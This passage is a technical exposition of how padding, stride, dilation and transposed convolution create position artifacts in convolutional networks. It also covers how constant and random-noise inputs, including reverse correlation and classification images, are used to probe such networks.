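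The researchers replaced the features entering the convolutional module with all zeros or all ones and retrained the model. Any information about the balls' positions then had to come from differences between parts of the module's output. They repeated this with four padding modes, with and without biases. The table gives the error over the first 20 predicted frames (squared distance times 1,000; lower is better).

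| Features entering the module | Zero padding, with biases | Zero padding, no biases | Reflect, replicate or circular padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the video | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7–2.9 |
| All zeros | 3.0 | 144.4 | 144.3–144.4 |
| All ones | 3.1 | 3.4 | 144.4 |

With biases, a constant input worked under zero padding and failed under the other three modes. Under those modes the module's output is uniform, so every box cuts out an identical piece and the second network cannot distinguish one ball's position from another's. This explains why the errors in the failed runs are almost the same.

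The runs without biases also match the calculation. If the input, padding and biases are all zero, every later layer is zero too, so zero padding doesn't help. With an input of ones, the first layer's filters receive zeros at the border and ones elsewhere, and the model recovers nearly all of its accuracy.

The gap between 2.7 and 3.0 is small because the table never changes in this dataset and all balls have the same physical properties, so there is little to predict from besides position. When the researchers added a vertical bar at a random place in each clip, the gap widened, with an error of 3.7 for zeros and 0.9 for the video. They also trained each model on the constant it later received, so the filters could learn to build a position signal from the padding. The experiment shows that padding can supply such a signal across a whole map. It does not measure how much a detector trained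 on photographs, which has other sources of information, relies on its padding.

### A digit that grows from the border

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to reproduce their input, using a single training image, a handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels. Networks of up to five layers learned to copy new images fairly well, apart from some artifacts at the borders. A 20-layer network produced a 7 for almost any input, apparently by using its padding to construct the digit.

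To draw the 7, the network needed to know where in the image each stroke belonged, but a convolution applies the same weights and bias everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues fed it images of other sizes, the parts of the 7 kept their places relative to the corners. In the intermediate maps, the pattern grew inward from the boundary over the last several layers. The researchers hypothesized that the network used padding artifacts as its cue for position.

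The band widths calculated above are consistent with this. The filters were 5×5, so each layer can carry the effect of the border two cells further. Seven layers are therefore enough to cover an image 28 pixels wide from both sides. In another test, the researchers fed images directly into the upper ten layers, and these alone began to construct the 7. On an image more than 80 pixels wide, 20 layers would leave a central area that the padding cannot affect.

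The border was easy to detect because preprocessing changed the digits' black background to about −0.42, so the padded zeros differed from it in the first layer. The training was also extreme. By contrast, a network of the same depth trained on 60,000 digits learned to copy images reasonably well, including images that were not digits. The 7 shows how much structure padding can support when training rewards nothing else, but most networks are not trained this way.

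Image generators may be a more ordinary case, since they have to decide where things go. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) argues from theory and experiments that zero padding gives convolutional generators spatial information by accident, and that generators, unlike recognition networks, need this information to work well. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains why padding is such a clear signal in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A pixel in a noisy image has zero probability of being exactly zero, so a patch that includes padded zeros must come from the border, and the zeros indicate which part of it. An image of zeros removes this cue from the first layer, because every patch looks like padding.

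## Tracing a pattern to padding, stride and dilation

A constant input can show that a network produces a pattern by itself, but not which part of the network causes it. To find out, a researcher changes one architectural choice, feeds in the same image again and compares the maps. If the row of six zeros from the previous section is run through the same weights with replicate padding instead of zero padding, every cell of layers 2, 3 and 4 has its layer's interior value (1.5, 2.25 and 3.375), so the uneven values came from the zero padding.

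Padding mode, dilation and image size are easy to change in a trained network because the weights keep the same shape. But the network learned those weights under the old settings. A network that learned to correct for zeros at its border will keep correcting for them after they are removed, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the zeros were useful. Retraining avoids this problem but changes every weight. Training runs also differ under identical settings, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each version.

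Cropping the edges of the maps is quicker. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* cropped the maps of its group of unselective units, and found padding artifacts in a second model as well. Cropping shows where a pattern lies but not whether padding caused it, because a pattern near the edge can also come from the photographs.

When the input is constant, stride and dilation cannot create a pattern in the output of an ordinary convolution, though both can change one that the padding creates. *Offset equivariant networks and their applications* (2022) extends this to any image. If the padding takes its values from the input, adding the same offset to every pixel changes the output by the same amount at every position, whatever the stride or dilation.

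| Pattern with a constant input | Change to try | Expected result if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lines along the borders | Replicate padding instead of zeros | The map becomes uniform |
| Different lines on opposite sides | An image size that uses the padding evenly | The sides become more alike, unless the weights are asymmetric |
| Lines at regular intervals from the border | A smaller dilation | The intervals shrink in proportion |
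| A grid across the whole map | Resizing plus convolution instead of transposed convolution | The grid disappears |

The last change replaces a layer, so it usually requires retraining.

### When the padding does not fit

Let a layer have $h_{in}$ input rows, $h_{out}$ output rows, a filter $k$ rows high, a stride of $s$, and $p$ rows of padding at the top and at the bottom. The first filter position covers rows 1 to $k$ of the padded input. Each further position lies $s$ rows lower, so the last one ends at row $s(h_{out}-1)+k$. The padded input has $h_{in}+2p$ rows, and the filter uses all of them only if the two numbers are equal:

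$$h_{in}=s\,(h_{out}-1)+k-2p.$$

Alsallakh and colleagues derive this condition and require it at every layer that shrinks the maps. The same applies to columns. For a 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 and one row of padding on each side, a single pixel makes the difference:

| Input rows | Padded rows | Output rows | Rows the filter uses | Rows of zeros used (top, bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 226 | 112 | 225 | 1, 0 |
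| 225 | 227 | 113 | 227 | 1, 1 |

In PyTorch, which pads both sides equally, the filter never reaches the zeros at the bottom and on the right with an input size of 224. TensorFlow's automatic padding adds only one row at the bottom and one column on the right, so the filter reaches zeros on those sides instead.

ResNet and MobileNet classifiers shrink their maps five times. An image 224 pixels wide gives widths of 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. Every shrinking layer receives a map of even width, so all five use more padding on one side than the other. An image 225 pixels wide gives widths of 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and every shrinking layer uses the padding equally on both sides. The same is true of other sizes that are one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193 and 257. At 227, the first layer uses the padding equally, but the next shrinking layer receives a map 114 cells wide and uses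 it unequally. A ResNet's first layer has 7×7 filters and three rows of zeros on each side. At 224 it uses three rows at the top and two at the bottom, so the imbalance there is smaller.

VGG-16 shrinks its maps with 2×2 pooling and no padding, so the condition becomes $h_{in}=2h_{out}$. An input size of 224 satisfies this, but at 225 the pooling leaves out a row and a column of real values.

Researchers who build networks to treat rotated images alike found the condition earlier. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) requires the image size to equal the filter width plus a multiple of the stride. If a filter skips the right-hand column, after a quarter turn it skips a different edge, and the two outputs no longer match. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) avoids the mismatch by using convolutions with a stride of 1 followed by max pooling. *A Data and Compute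 Efficient Design for Limited-Resources Deep Learning* (2020) keeps strided convolutions but adapts the compact network MobileNetV2 so that all its maps have odd widths.

In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) directly tested the effect of changing the image size by one pixel. They built a small network that should give the same output for an image and its quarter turn, with a 3×3 filter, a stride of 2 and one cell of padding, and trained it to tell the two apart. It did so perfectly with 32×32 images but could not with 33×33 images. Larger networks also learned to exploit the mismatch without being trained to tell rotations apart. In a rotation-equivariant ResNet trained on tissue images, which have no natural upright position, the mismatch in the last stage grew during training.

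### How one-sided zeros shape the filters

Uneven padding also changes what a network learns. In their 2021 workshop paper, Alsallakh and colleagues compared two averages for each 3×3 convolution in ResNet-50. The mean patch averages the 3×3 pieces of padded input that the layer receives over all positions, channels and training images, though a few hundred images give a good approximation. The mean filter averages the layer's 3×3 weights over all its filters and channels.

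The effect on the mean patch is easy to calculate for a map that is 1 everywhere. The last strided layer of a ResNet shrinks a map from 14 cells to 7 for a 224-pixel image, and from 15 to 8 for a 225-pixel image. At 224, one position in seven has zeros in the left column of its patch, and none has zeros in the right column. The mean patches are:

```
224-pixel image        225-pixel image
0.73  0.86  0.86       0.77  0.88  0.77
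0.86  1.00  1.00       0.88  1.00  0.88
0.86  1.00  1.00       0.77  0.88  0.77
```

A weight that multiplies a zero receives no training signal from that position. With 224-pixel inputs, the weights at the top and left of a filter therefore train on different statistics from those at the bottom and right.

In the trained ResNet-50, most mean patches were symmetric. All the clear exceptions occurred at 224, in the inputs of the three strided 3×3 layers or of layers just before them. The mean filters of the strided layers had similar asymmetries. Both kinds of asymmetry disappeared in the network trained at 225. The frequency of zeros does not fully explain the asymmetry, which was very clear in the first of the three strided layers even though the filter overlaps the zeros on the left at only one position in 28. One later layer had an asymmetric mean filter although its mean patch was symmetric,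 and this asymmetry also disappeared at 225.

Other comparisons in the ICLR paper by Alsallakh and colleagues help separate the effect of zero padding from that of image size. ResNets trained at 224 with circular padding had highly symmetric mean filters. VGG-16 trained at 225 had mostly symmetric ones, even though its pooling layers dropped a row and a column each time the map width was odd. There was thus little asymmetry when an awkward image size was used without zero padding, or when the layers used the zeros evenly. Alternating the padded side from one strided layer to the next didn't help, because each layer still had its zeros on the same side throughout training.

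Filters can be asymmetric for reasons other than padding. Alsallakh and colleagues note that handwritten digits could produce asymmetry because they contain many vertical strokes. They also discuss horizontal bands in the last-layer filters of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Earlier research traced these bands to global average pooling, which averages each final map into a single number. The training data probably also contribute, since the bands resemble the difference in brightness between the top and bottom of the average ImageNet photograph. Asymmetries are harder to expose in filters larger than 3×3 unless the researcher first reduces the weights toward the filter's edges.

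### Accuracy at 224 and 225 pixels

Alsallakh and colleagues trained five ImageNet classifiers at both sizes and reported these accuracies in 2020:

| Network | 224 × 224 | 225 × 225 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

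The extra row and column had a constant value and lay on a randomly chosen side, so the larger images showed no more of the scene. However, the final map grew from 7×7 to 8×8, so the last stage of the network computed 31% more positions. The paper reports no control for this. In these networks, image sizes from 193 to 224 produce a 7×7 final map, and sizes from 225 to 256 produce an 8×8 map. The step from 224 to 225 therefore corrects the padding and enlarges the final map at the same time.

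The VGG results do not separate the two explanations either. Alsallakh and colleagues report that image size did not affect VGG's accuracy, but VGG's final map is 7×7 at both sizes. A better control would keep ResNet's input size at 224 and randomly choose, for each training image, which side of the strided layers receives the zeros. This would balance the padding over training without enlarging any map. Repeated runs would also help, since the gains are small and the paper gives one accuracy per network and size.

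In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) compared input sizes of 224 and 225 for ResNet-50 as part of a study of mirrored images. The table shows their results and those of Edixhoven and colleagues for a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18.

| Network and training | Uneven padding | Even padding |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50, penalized for treating mirror images differently | 75.4% | 74.4% |
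| ResNet-50, self-supervised training (SimSiam) | 68.3% | 68.0% |
| Rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 | 72.48% | 72.55% |

Bökman and Kahl conclude that input size does not seem to affect accuracy much. In the first and third rows, they trained only the 225-pixel network and used published weights for the other. In the second row, they trained both, and the network with the larger input scored one point lower. None of their comparisons controls for the size of the final map. The evidence for a general gain in accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore weak.

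Uneven padding has a clearer effect on symmetry. Bökman and Kahl flipped every filter of the trained ResNet-50 from left to right. The training images included mirrored copies, so a network without a preferred side should lose little accuracy. At an image size of 225, accuracy stayed at 76.4%, but at 224 it fell from 76.1% to 74.6% because the padding zeros were on the wrong side for the flipped filters. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe and a different image size lost no accuracy when they tested it at 224, so uneven padding doesn't always cause this loss.

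Rotation produced a larger difference. When Edixhoven and colleagues averaged ImageNet accuracy over the four quarter turns, the network with even padding stayed at 72.55%, while the other fell to 60.01%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, however, the network that violated the condition did better on upright images (94.80% against 93.41%), because the ability to distinguish orientations helped there.

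### Repeated lines from dilation

The zero-valued input to DeepLab-V3, the street-scene network described earlier, produced several parallel lines in some maps of a late layer. Dilation can create such lines by copying an earlier border artifact. In the next example, an earlier layer has raised the first cell of the input row to 3. The filter has weights (−1, 2, 0.5) and no bias, and the row is padded with zeros.

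```
cell          1     2     3     4     5     6    7    8    9    10   11   12
input         3     1     1     1     1     1    1    1    1    1    1    1
dilation 1    6.5  -0.5   1.5   1.5   1.5   1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5  1
dilation 4    6.5   2.5   2.5   2.5  -0.5   1.5  1.5  1.5  1    1    1    1
```

With dilation 1, the high first cell affects itself and its neighbor. With dilation 4, the filter reads cells four apart, so the first cell affects cells 1 and 5. In a two-dimensional map, this produces a bright line at the edge and a dark one four cells further in. The padding also affects four cells at each end instead of one. Another layer with the same dilation can copy the pattern to cell 9.

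Undilated filters can also produce parallel lines, as the growth of the border band showed, but those lines start out next to each other. Dilation copies lines one dilation step apart, even in a larger image, so measuring the spacing is an easy first test. Rerunning the image with the same weights and a smaller dilation is a more direct test.

Alsallakh and colleagues say that dilation is one influence on the form artifacts take, but they do not publish a zero-input run of DeepLab with a different dilation. The explanation for DeepLab's lines therefore rests on this arithmetic, not on an experiment.

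### Checkerboards from transposed convolution

A regular grid in the middle of a map, far from any border, points to transposed convolution, the exception noted in the previous section. Each input cell adds a weighted copy of itself to several output cells, and the stride sets the distance between copies. Let the filter be three cells wide with every weight equal to 1, and let the stride be 2:

```
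input cells            1     1     1     1
first cell adds        1  1  1
second cell adds             1  1  1
third cell adds                    1  1  1
fourth cell adds                         1  1  1
output                 1  1  2  1  2  1  2  1  1
```

Away from the ends, the output for the constant input is 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some cells are four times as large as others. An ordinary convolution with the same weights and stride adds three ones at every interior position and produces 3, 3, 3.

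Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards in generated images to this overlap, which is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the filter width. Training can remove the pattern in principle. With a single channel and a stride of 2, the weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 turn a constant into a constant, because the middle weight equals the sum of the outer two. But avoiding the pattern restricts which filters the network can use, and Odena and colleagues report that it is hard for networks to avoid the artifacts completely. At the same stride, a filter of width 4 gives every interior output cell two contributions, but the output still alternates if the sum of the first and third weights differs from the sum of the second and fourth. Models with such filters also had artifacts, though these seemed milder.

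Odena and colleagues changed the type of one layer at a time. A generator with transposed convolutions in its last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer was a transposed convolution, the four-pixel pattern disappeared. Replacing that layer too, with nearest-neighbor resizing followed by an ordinary convolution, removed the two-pixel pattern. They found the same differences in untrained generators with random weights, so the patterns came from the architecture, not the training data. The replacement also worked in a network that redraws photographs in an artist's style.

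Ordinary strided convolution can still cause checkerboards in gradients, because computing its gradient involves a transposed convolution. Some pixels then receive a much larger gradient than their neighbors. Odena and colleagues observed this in a generative adversarial network, where a second network, the discriminator, judges the generator's images during training. A stride of 2 in the discriminator's first layer led to strong two-pixel patterns in the generated images, while a stride of 1 led to very mild ones. A checkerboard in a gradient-based explanation of a classifier therefore probably won't appear in the classifier's feature maps.

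### Counting the paths from each pixel

A foveation map isolates the arithmetic by removing the learned weights. Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight in a network to 1 and counted the paths from each input pixel to the final convolutional layer. For one layer with a filter three cells wide, a stride of 2 and one padded cell on each side, the counts are:

```
row of five cells    1  2  1  2  1
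row of six cells     1  2  1  2  1  1
```

The alternation is the same as in the transposed convolution, since counting backward from the output reverses the layer. The row of five is symmetric, but in the row of six the filter never reaches the padding on the right, so the last cell breaks the symmetry.

In full networks, ResNet-50 had a symmetric map with an input size of 257 pixels, but with 256, the pixels toward the bottom and right had fewer paths. VGG-19 showed no checkerboard, because its pooling windows are two cells wide and do not overlap. When the researchers widened the windows to three cells, a checkerboard appeared. Using a dilation of 2 in all of VGG-19's convolutions doubled the width of the affected zone at the border.

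These maps require no photographs or training, so a developer can use them to check a design before training it. But they count every path equally. In a trained network, a path through weights close to zero contributes almost nothing to the output, and paths with opposite signs can cancel. An uneven map shows that some pixels lie on more paths than others, but the trained network may not depend on them to the same degree.

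### Other ways to fill the edge

If the padding is the cause, the next step is to choose a replacement. Alsallakh and colleagues compared several padding methods in ResNet-18. With zero padding, strong asymmetric lines accumulated in the deeper layers, while circular, symmetric and reflect padding largely prevented them.

They also tested partial convolution, which treats the cells outside the map as missing and scales up the result from the remaining ones. At a left border, a 3×3 filter covers six real cells, so partial convolution multiplies their sum by 9/6. This scaling is exact for a filter that averages its nine cells. The edge filter from the first worked example gives a sum of 3 at the left border of an image of ones, and the scaling raises it to 4.5, further from the interior value of 0. A constant input can therefore still reveal a border. In the ResNet-18 test, partial convolution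 kept the mean maps highly symmetric, although its scaling could disturb the noise pattern at the boundary.

Linear prediction, from *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, estimates the missing values from the map itself. The simplest version subtracts the channel's mean and finds the factor that best predicts each cell from its neighbor. It then multiplies by that factor at each step outward from the border and adds the mean back. If the mean is 5, the border cell is 9 and the factor is 0.5, the padded cells are 7, 6 and 5.5. A factor of 1 would give replicate padding. A uniform map stays uniform because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. Larger versions predict each cell from several neighbors.

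For each padding method, the study trained a small network from scratch to enlarge satellite images fourfold, using up to 12 random seeds. The baseline pads the convolutions with zeros and uses replicate padding in a separate upscaling step. The table gives the speed of the trained network and the change in squared error relative to that baseline.

| Padding | Whole image | Outermost ring | Million pixels per second |
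|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, with replicate in upscaling | 0 | 0 | 964 |
| Zeros throughout | +0.09% | +1.32% | 960 |
| Replicate | −0.39% | +0.28% | 870 |
| Linear prediction from 2×3 cells | −0.71% | −1.90% | 480 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | +2.38% | +11.98% | 758 |

Zeros, replicate padding and linear prediction ended up within about 1% of each other over the whole image. Inside a trained network, zeros estimated the missing values with up to 40 times the error of the other two, but the network learned to correct this difference. Replicate padding was slightly worse than the baseline in the outermost ring, perhaps because zeros mark the edge more clearly and so make it easier to correct.

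Training without the edge supports this interpretation. When the researchers left the outer rings out of the training loss, the network was no longer trained to correct errors there, and zero padding produced up to ten times as much error in those rings as the other two methods. In the part of the image still included in the loss, the choice of padding mattered less, and with five rings removed, all three methods performed equally well.

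The network had only about 219,000 weights and worked on satellite images, which have no natural frame. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* cautions that its results may not apply to other architectures and tasks. For photographs of objects, where position in the frame can matter, a network with linear prediction padding might need another source of location information.

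## Random inputs

Researchers use noise images in two ways. In noise averaging, they feed the network many noise images and average the feature maps position by position to find activation that depends on location. In reverse correlation, they average the noise images themselves, weighted or sorted by the response each one caused, to estimate what a unit or class responds to.

### Averaging the maps

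Because every pixel of a random input has the same distribution, a filter that covers nine real pixels has the same expected activation wherever it lies. At a zero-padded border, some of the nine cells always hold zeros, and the expected activation can differ. For noise image $s$, the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$A^{(s)}(i,j)=E(i,j)+r^{(s)}(i,j),$$

where $E$ is the expected value and $r$ is a random part with a mean of zero. Averaging over $k$ independent images leaves $E$ unchanged. If the random part has standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum of $k$ of them has variance $k\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ gives a variance of $\sigma^2/k$, so the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

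Suppose the input to the edge filter from the first worked convolution, with −1, 0 and 1 in each row and a bias of 1, is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In the interior, the filter's output before the ReLU has mean 1 and variance 6, because each of the six nonzero weights adds 1 to the variance. At the left and right borders, three of those weights multiply padding zeros, so the variance falls to 3 but the mean is still 1. The averaged map is therefore flat before the ReLU. The ReLU removes the negative values, which raises the mean more where the variance is larger. The expected activation becomes 1.56 in the interior, 1.30 at the left and right borders and 1.40 at the top and bottom. Padding therefore lowers the average activation at all four borders, whereas with a white image it raised this filter's output at the left border and lowered it at the right.

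The standard deviation of an interior activation after the ReLU is 1.76, which gives these errors:

| Noise images | Typical error in one cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 |
| 4,800 | 0.025 |

The left border is only 0.25 below the interior, so 20 or 30 images would not reveal the difference in a single cell of a single map. Averaging along the whole border makes it easier to see, and the mean feature map also averages over filters. But neighboring cells share pixels and all the filters receive the same noise, so this extra averaging helps less than it would if the values were independent.

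In deeper layers, receptive fields overlap more, so the noise left after averaging forms blotches that can look like artifacts. Repeating the average with new images distinguishes them, because only the artifacts stay in place. The difference between the two averages also shows how large the error is.

### Networks that copy values into their padding

Unlike a constant input, noise can test symmetric, reflect and replicate padding, because copying pixels changes the statistics of the patches at the border. For example, a 3×3 filter with every weight equal to 1/3 and no bias has an output variance of 1 in the interior when the input is unit Gaussian noise. At the left border, symmetric padding repeats the first column, so each row contributes twice the first pixel plus the second, divided by 3. This raises the variance to 5/3, which also raises the mean after the ReLU.

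| Padding | Image of ones: interior, left border | Unit Gaussian noise: interior, left border |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3, 2 | 0.40, 0.33 |
| Symmetric, reflect or replicate | 3, 3 | 0.40, 0.52 |
| Circular | 3, 3 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Circular padding passes both tests here because pixels from the opposite side are independent of those at the border, just as neighboring pixels are.

Some filters respond even more clearly to copied pixels. With symmetric padding, a filter with weights −1, 1 and 0 in each row takes the difference between each pixel on the left border and its copy. Its output there is exactly 0 for every image, while its interior average after the ReLU is 0.98. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) reports that zero, reflect, replicate and circular padding all leave consistent patterns that suitable filters can detect. To avoid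 such patterns, the paper also tests padding drawn from a normal distribution matched to the nearest part of the map, but the network still developed a position pattern during training. On a flat area this padding nearly repeats the neighboring value, so a constant input would be a poor test of it.

Alsallakh and colleagues checked the traffic-light detector with symmetric padding on 30 images of uniform noise. The averaged maps were largely flat, and the lines seen under zero padding had mostly disappeared. However, the zero-padded maps came from an image of zeros, so both the padding and the input differed. Their comparison of padding methods in ResNet-18 avoids this problem because they averaged each map over 20 random images. Averages of 20 or 30 images can rule out lines as strong as those under zero padding, but not a faint border effect like the one in the table above.

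Noise can serve as a third content-free image, alongside the all-black and all-white images on which Islam and colleagues tested the position readout. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) used natural, black, white and noise images to compare the position information in an ordinary VGG-16 with that in a version using the paper's Random Padding method in its first two padded layers.

### Sorting the noise by the response

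Reverse correlation comes from research on nerve cells. Experimenters show an animal random flicker, record the cell's electrical pulses, or spikes, and average the images that came just before them. For a network unit with nonnegative response $y_i$ to noise image $x_i$, this spike-triggered average is

$$a=\frac{\sum_i y_i x_i}{\sum_i y_i}-\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the noise images.

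The related method for decisions is the classification image, which originated in experiments on human vision. On each trial, an observer sees one of two signals mixed with noise and says which it was. If $\bar{n}^{sr}$ is the average noise on trials with signal $s$ and response $r$, the classification image is

$$c=(\bar{n}^{12}+\bar{n}^{22})-(\bar{n}^{11}+\bar{n}^{21}).$$

Bright areas in $c$ are places where added brightness made the observer more likely to answer 2. When the images are pure noise, $c$ is the average of the images the observer called 2 minus the average of those called 1. Murray's review, *Classification images* (2011), describes later refinements, including statistical tests and prior assumptions that reduce the number of dimensions. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) adapted the method for computer vision.

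*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives a short proof that the spike-triggered average, which weights each noise image by the response to it, is proportional to a unit's filter $w$ under two conditions. The response must depend on the image only through the weighted sum $w\cdot x$, and the noise must be spherically symmetric, meaning that images of equal vector length are equally likely. Each image $x$ then has a partner $x^*$, its reflection across the line along $w$. The partner has the same length, so it is equally likely, and the same weighted sum, so it causes the same average response. The sum $x+x^*$ lies along $w$ because the components perpendicular to $w$ cancel. All images can be paired in this way, so the spike-triggered average also lies along $w$. Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance in every pixel meets the symmetry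 condition.

For the edge filter with its ReLU, the calculation gives −0.42, 0 and 0.42 in each row, which is the original filter at a smaller scale. *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft textbook chapter, multiplies this average by the mean response and divides it by the variance of the noise to get the best linear estimate of the response. Here the result is −0.66, 0 and 0.66. The filter is active on 66% of the noise patches.

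Non-Gaussian noise can give the wrong filter. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, simulated a unit with an S-shaped response. With uniform noise, the estimated filter was skewed toward a corner of the cube that the noise fills. With images in which only one pixel differed from the background, it was skewed toward a single pixel. More data would not correct either error. According to Chichilnisky, non-Gaussian noise still works for purely linear units and for units whose only nonlinearity is setting negative sums to zero. These include ReLU units without a bias, but generally not those with one.

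The average also fails for a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, because the two cancel. In a simulation with 120,000 samples, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) found that the average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter for a unit that prefers one polarity, but only 0.061 for a unit that squares its weighted sum. Spike-triggered covariance, which looks for directions in which the images that cause a response have unusually high or low variance, recovered the squaring unit's filter with a correlation of 0.989. Simoncelli and colleagues point out that this method is guaranteed to give a correct result only with Gaussian noise.

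### Class templates from a million noise images

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied both methods to trained networks. They fed one million noise images to a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the images the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize as digits, although the network classified most of the noise as 8.

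To measure how much information the averages contained, the researchers used each class's average as a template. They multiplied each test image by each template, pixel by pixel, added the products, and chose the class with the highest total. The table compares the results with those from other templates. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Template for each class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.71% |
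| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% | – |
| Average training image | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% | – |

The convolutional network's templates contain some information about the classes, but much less than the network uses. Borji and Lin suggest that because these templates resemble digits, convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does. This is doubtful, because the logistic regression model's noise averages did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many images correctly as the convolutional network's templates. The CIFAR-10 averages did not resemble their classes either, and they scored nearly as well as those from the MNIST network.

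The MNIST templates show where ink matters for each digit. The network's last layers can respond differently to ink in different places because they are fully connected, with separate weights for each position. The network had no padding, so padding cannot be the source of this dependence on location.

A template can also reveal a location that the training data made important. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the top-left corner of half the training zeros and labeled them as ones. The network still performed well on clean digits but classified every zero with a cross as a one. The noise averages showed a strong spot where the cross had been, while an average of gradients over the training images showed only a slight trace. The noise test also needed no training images.

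The number of images needed depends on how the network divides the noise among its classes. On MNIST, the averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, the network classified 484,047 of a million structured-noise images as bags but only three as sandals, too few for a useful average image of 784 pixels.

### The ImageNet test

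To probe networks trained on ImageNet, Borji and Lin built one million noise images by combining Gabor wavelets (small striped patches) in ways based on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then tested the resulting templates on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, where chance accuracy was 0.1%.

| Network | Classes never predicted, of 1,000 | Template accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 564 | 0.180% |
| ResNet-101 | 539 | 0.152% |
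| VGG-19 | 994 | 0.074% |
| DenseNet-201 | 998 | 0.118% |
| GoogLeNet | 999 | 0.102% |

ResNet-152's templates classified 90 photographs correctly, compared with 50 expected by chance. DenseNet-201 put every noise image into one of two classes, so only those two had templates. Borji and Lin conclude that a million images were probably too few to cover all the classes. They also treat the empty classes as a sign of bias in the networks.

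Image size is another possible cause. The noise images were only 32 by 32 pixels, to save computation, while the networks had trained on images of 224 by 224. ResNet-152 halves its maps five times, which reduces a 32-pixel image to a single cell. In its last blocks, each 3×3 filter applies one weight to that cell and eight to padded zeros. With a 224-pixel image, the final map has 49 cells, and the filter applies all nine weights to real values at 25 of them. The predictions in this test may therefore reflect the padding as much as the noise, and the empty classes do not show how ResNet-152 would classify noise images of 224 by 224.

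Using the full size would require more images. Simoncelli and colleagues note that the accuracy of a spike-triggered average depends on the number of responses per stimulus dimension. A million noise images provide 1,276 per pixel for MNIST, 326 per value for a 32 by 32 color image (3,072 values), and fewer than seven per value for a 224 by 224 color image (150,528 values). The network also divides those images among 1,000 classes.

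### Filter estimates layer by layer

Borji and Lin also computed spike-triggered averages for individual units, again from one million random images. They did this for both convolutional layers of the MNIST network, with receptive fields of 5×5 and 14×14 pixels, and for four layers of a CIFAR-10 network, with receptive fields from 3×3 to 32×32. Many of the averages showed oriented edges. They reported that the first-layer averages matched the trained filters exactly.

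Chichilnisky's proof predicts this match, up to a scale factor, because a first-layer unit computes one weighted sum of the pixels and then applies a simple function. Anyone with access to the model can read this layer's weights directly, so the method adds no new information about the layer, but the match confirms that the recording code works. A deeper unit combines many rectified sums, so the proof does not apply. Its average is only a linear approximation to what the unit does and can be close to zero even if the unit is highly selective.

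In the CIFAR-10 network, some filters never responded to the noise, so Borji and Lin replaced the ReLU functions in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that also passes negative values. Every filter then gave a usable response, but the estimates describe the altered network. They also compared each class's average activations on noise and on real images, which were very similar in the fully connected layer just before the output and less similar in the convolutional layers. They note that the similarity near the output partly results from sorting the noise images into classes, because a noise image must produce suitable activations there to be assigned to a class.

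### A filter that noise almost never activates

If a filter has nine weights of 1/3 and a bias of −5, its weighted sum on unit Gaussian noise follows a standard normal distribution. The filter fires only when this sum exceeds 5, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. But on its matched pattern, a patch in which all nine pixels equal 2, the sum is 6 and the activation is 1. Such a patch is not unusual in a photograph, since white has a red value of 2.25 after ResNet-50's preprocessing.

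An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 49,284 full 3×3 patches. Thirty noise images would therefore make the filter fire 0.4 times on average. In most such runs, its map would be zero everywhere, so the filter would appear dead. A million images would produce about 14,000 firings, enough to estimate nine weights.

Adding more random images helps much less with large filters. If a filter has $n$ equal weights of $1/\sqrt{n}$, its weighted sum on unit noise has a standard deviation of 1 for any $n$, but a matched pattern of amplitude 2 produces $2\sqrt{n}$. That is 6 for nine weights and 136 for the 4,608 weights of a 3×3 filter with 512 input channels. The second figure is only a rough guide because the inputs to a deep layer are not independent unit noise, but it shows how a deep filter can have a threshold that its preferred pattern easily exceeds and noise will never reach.

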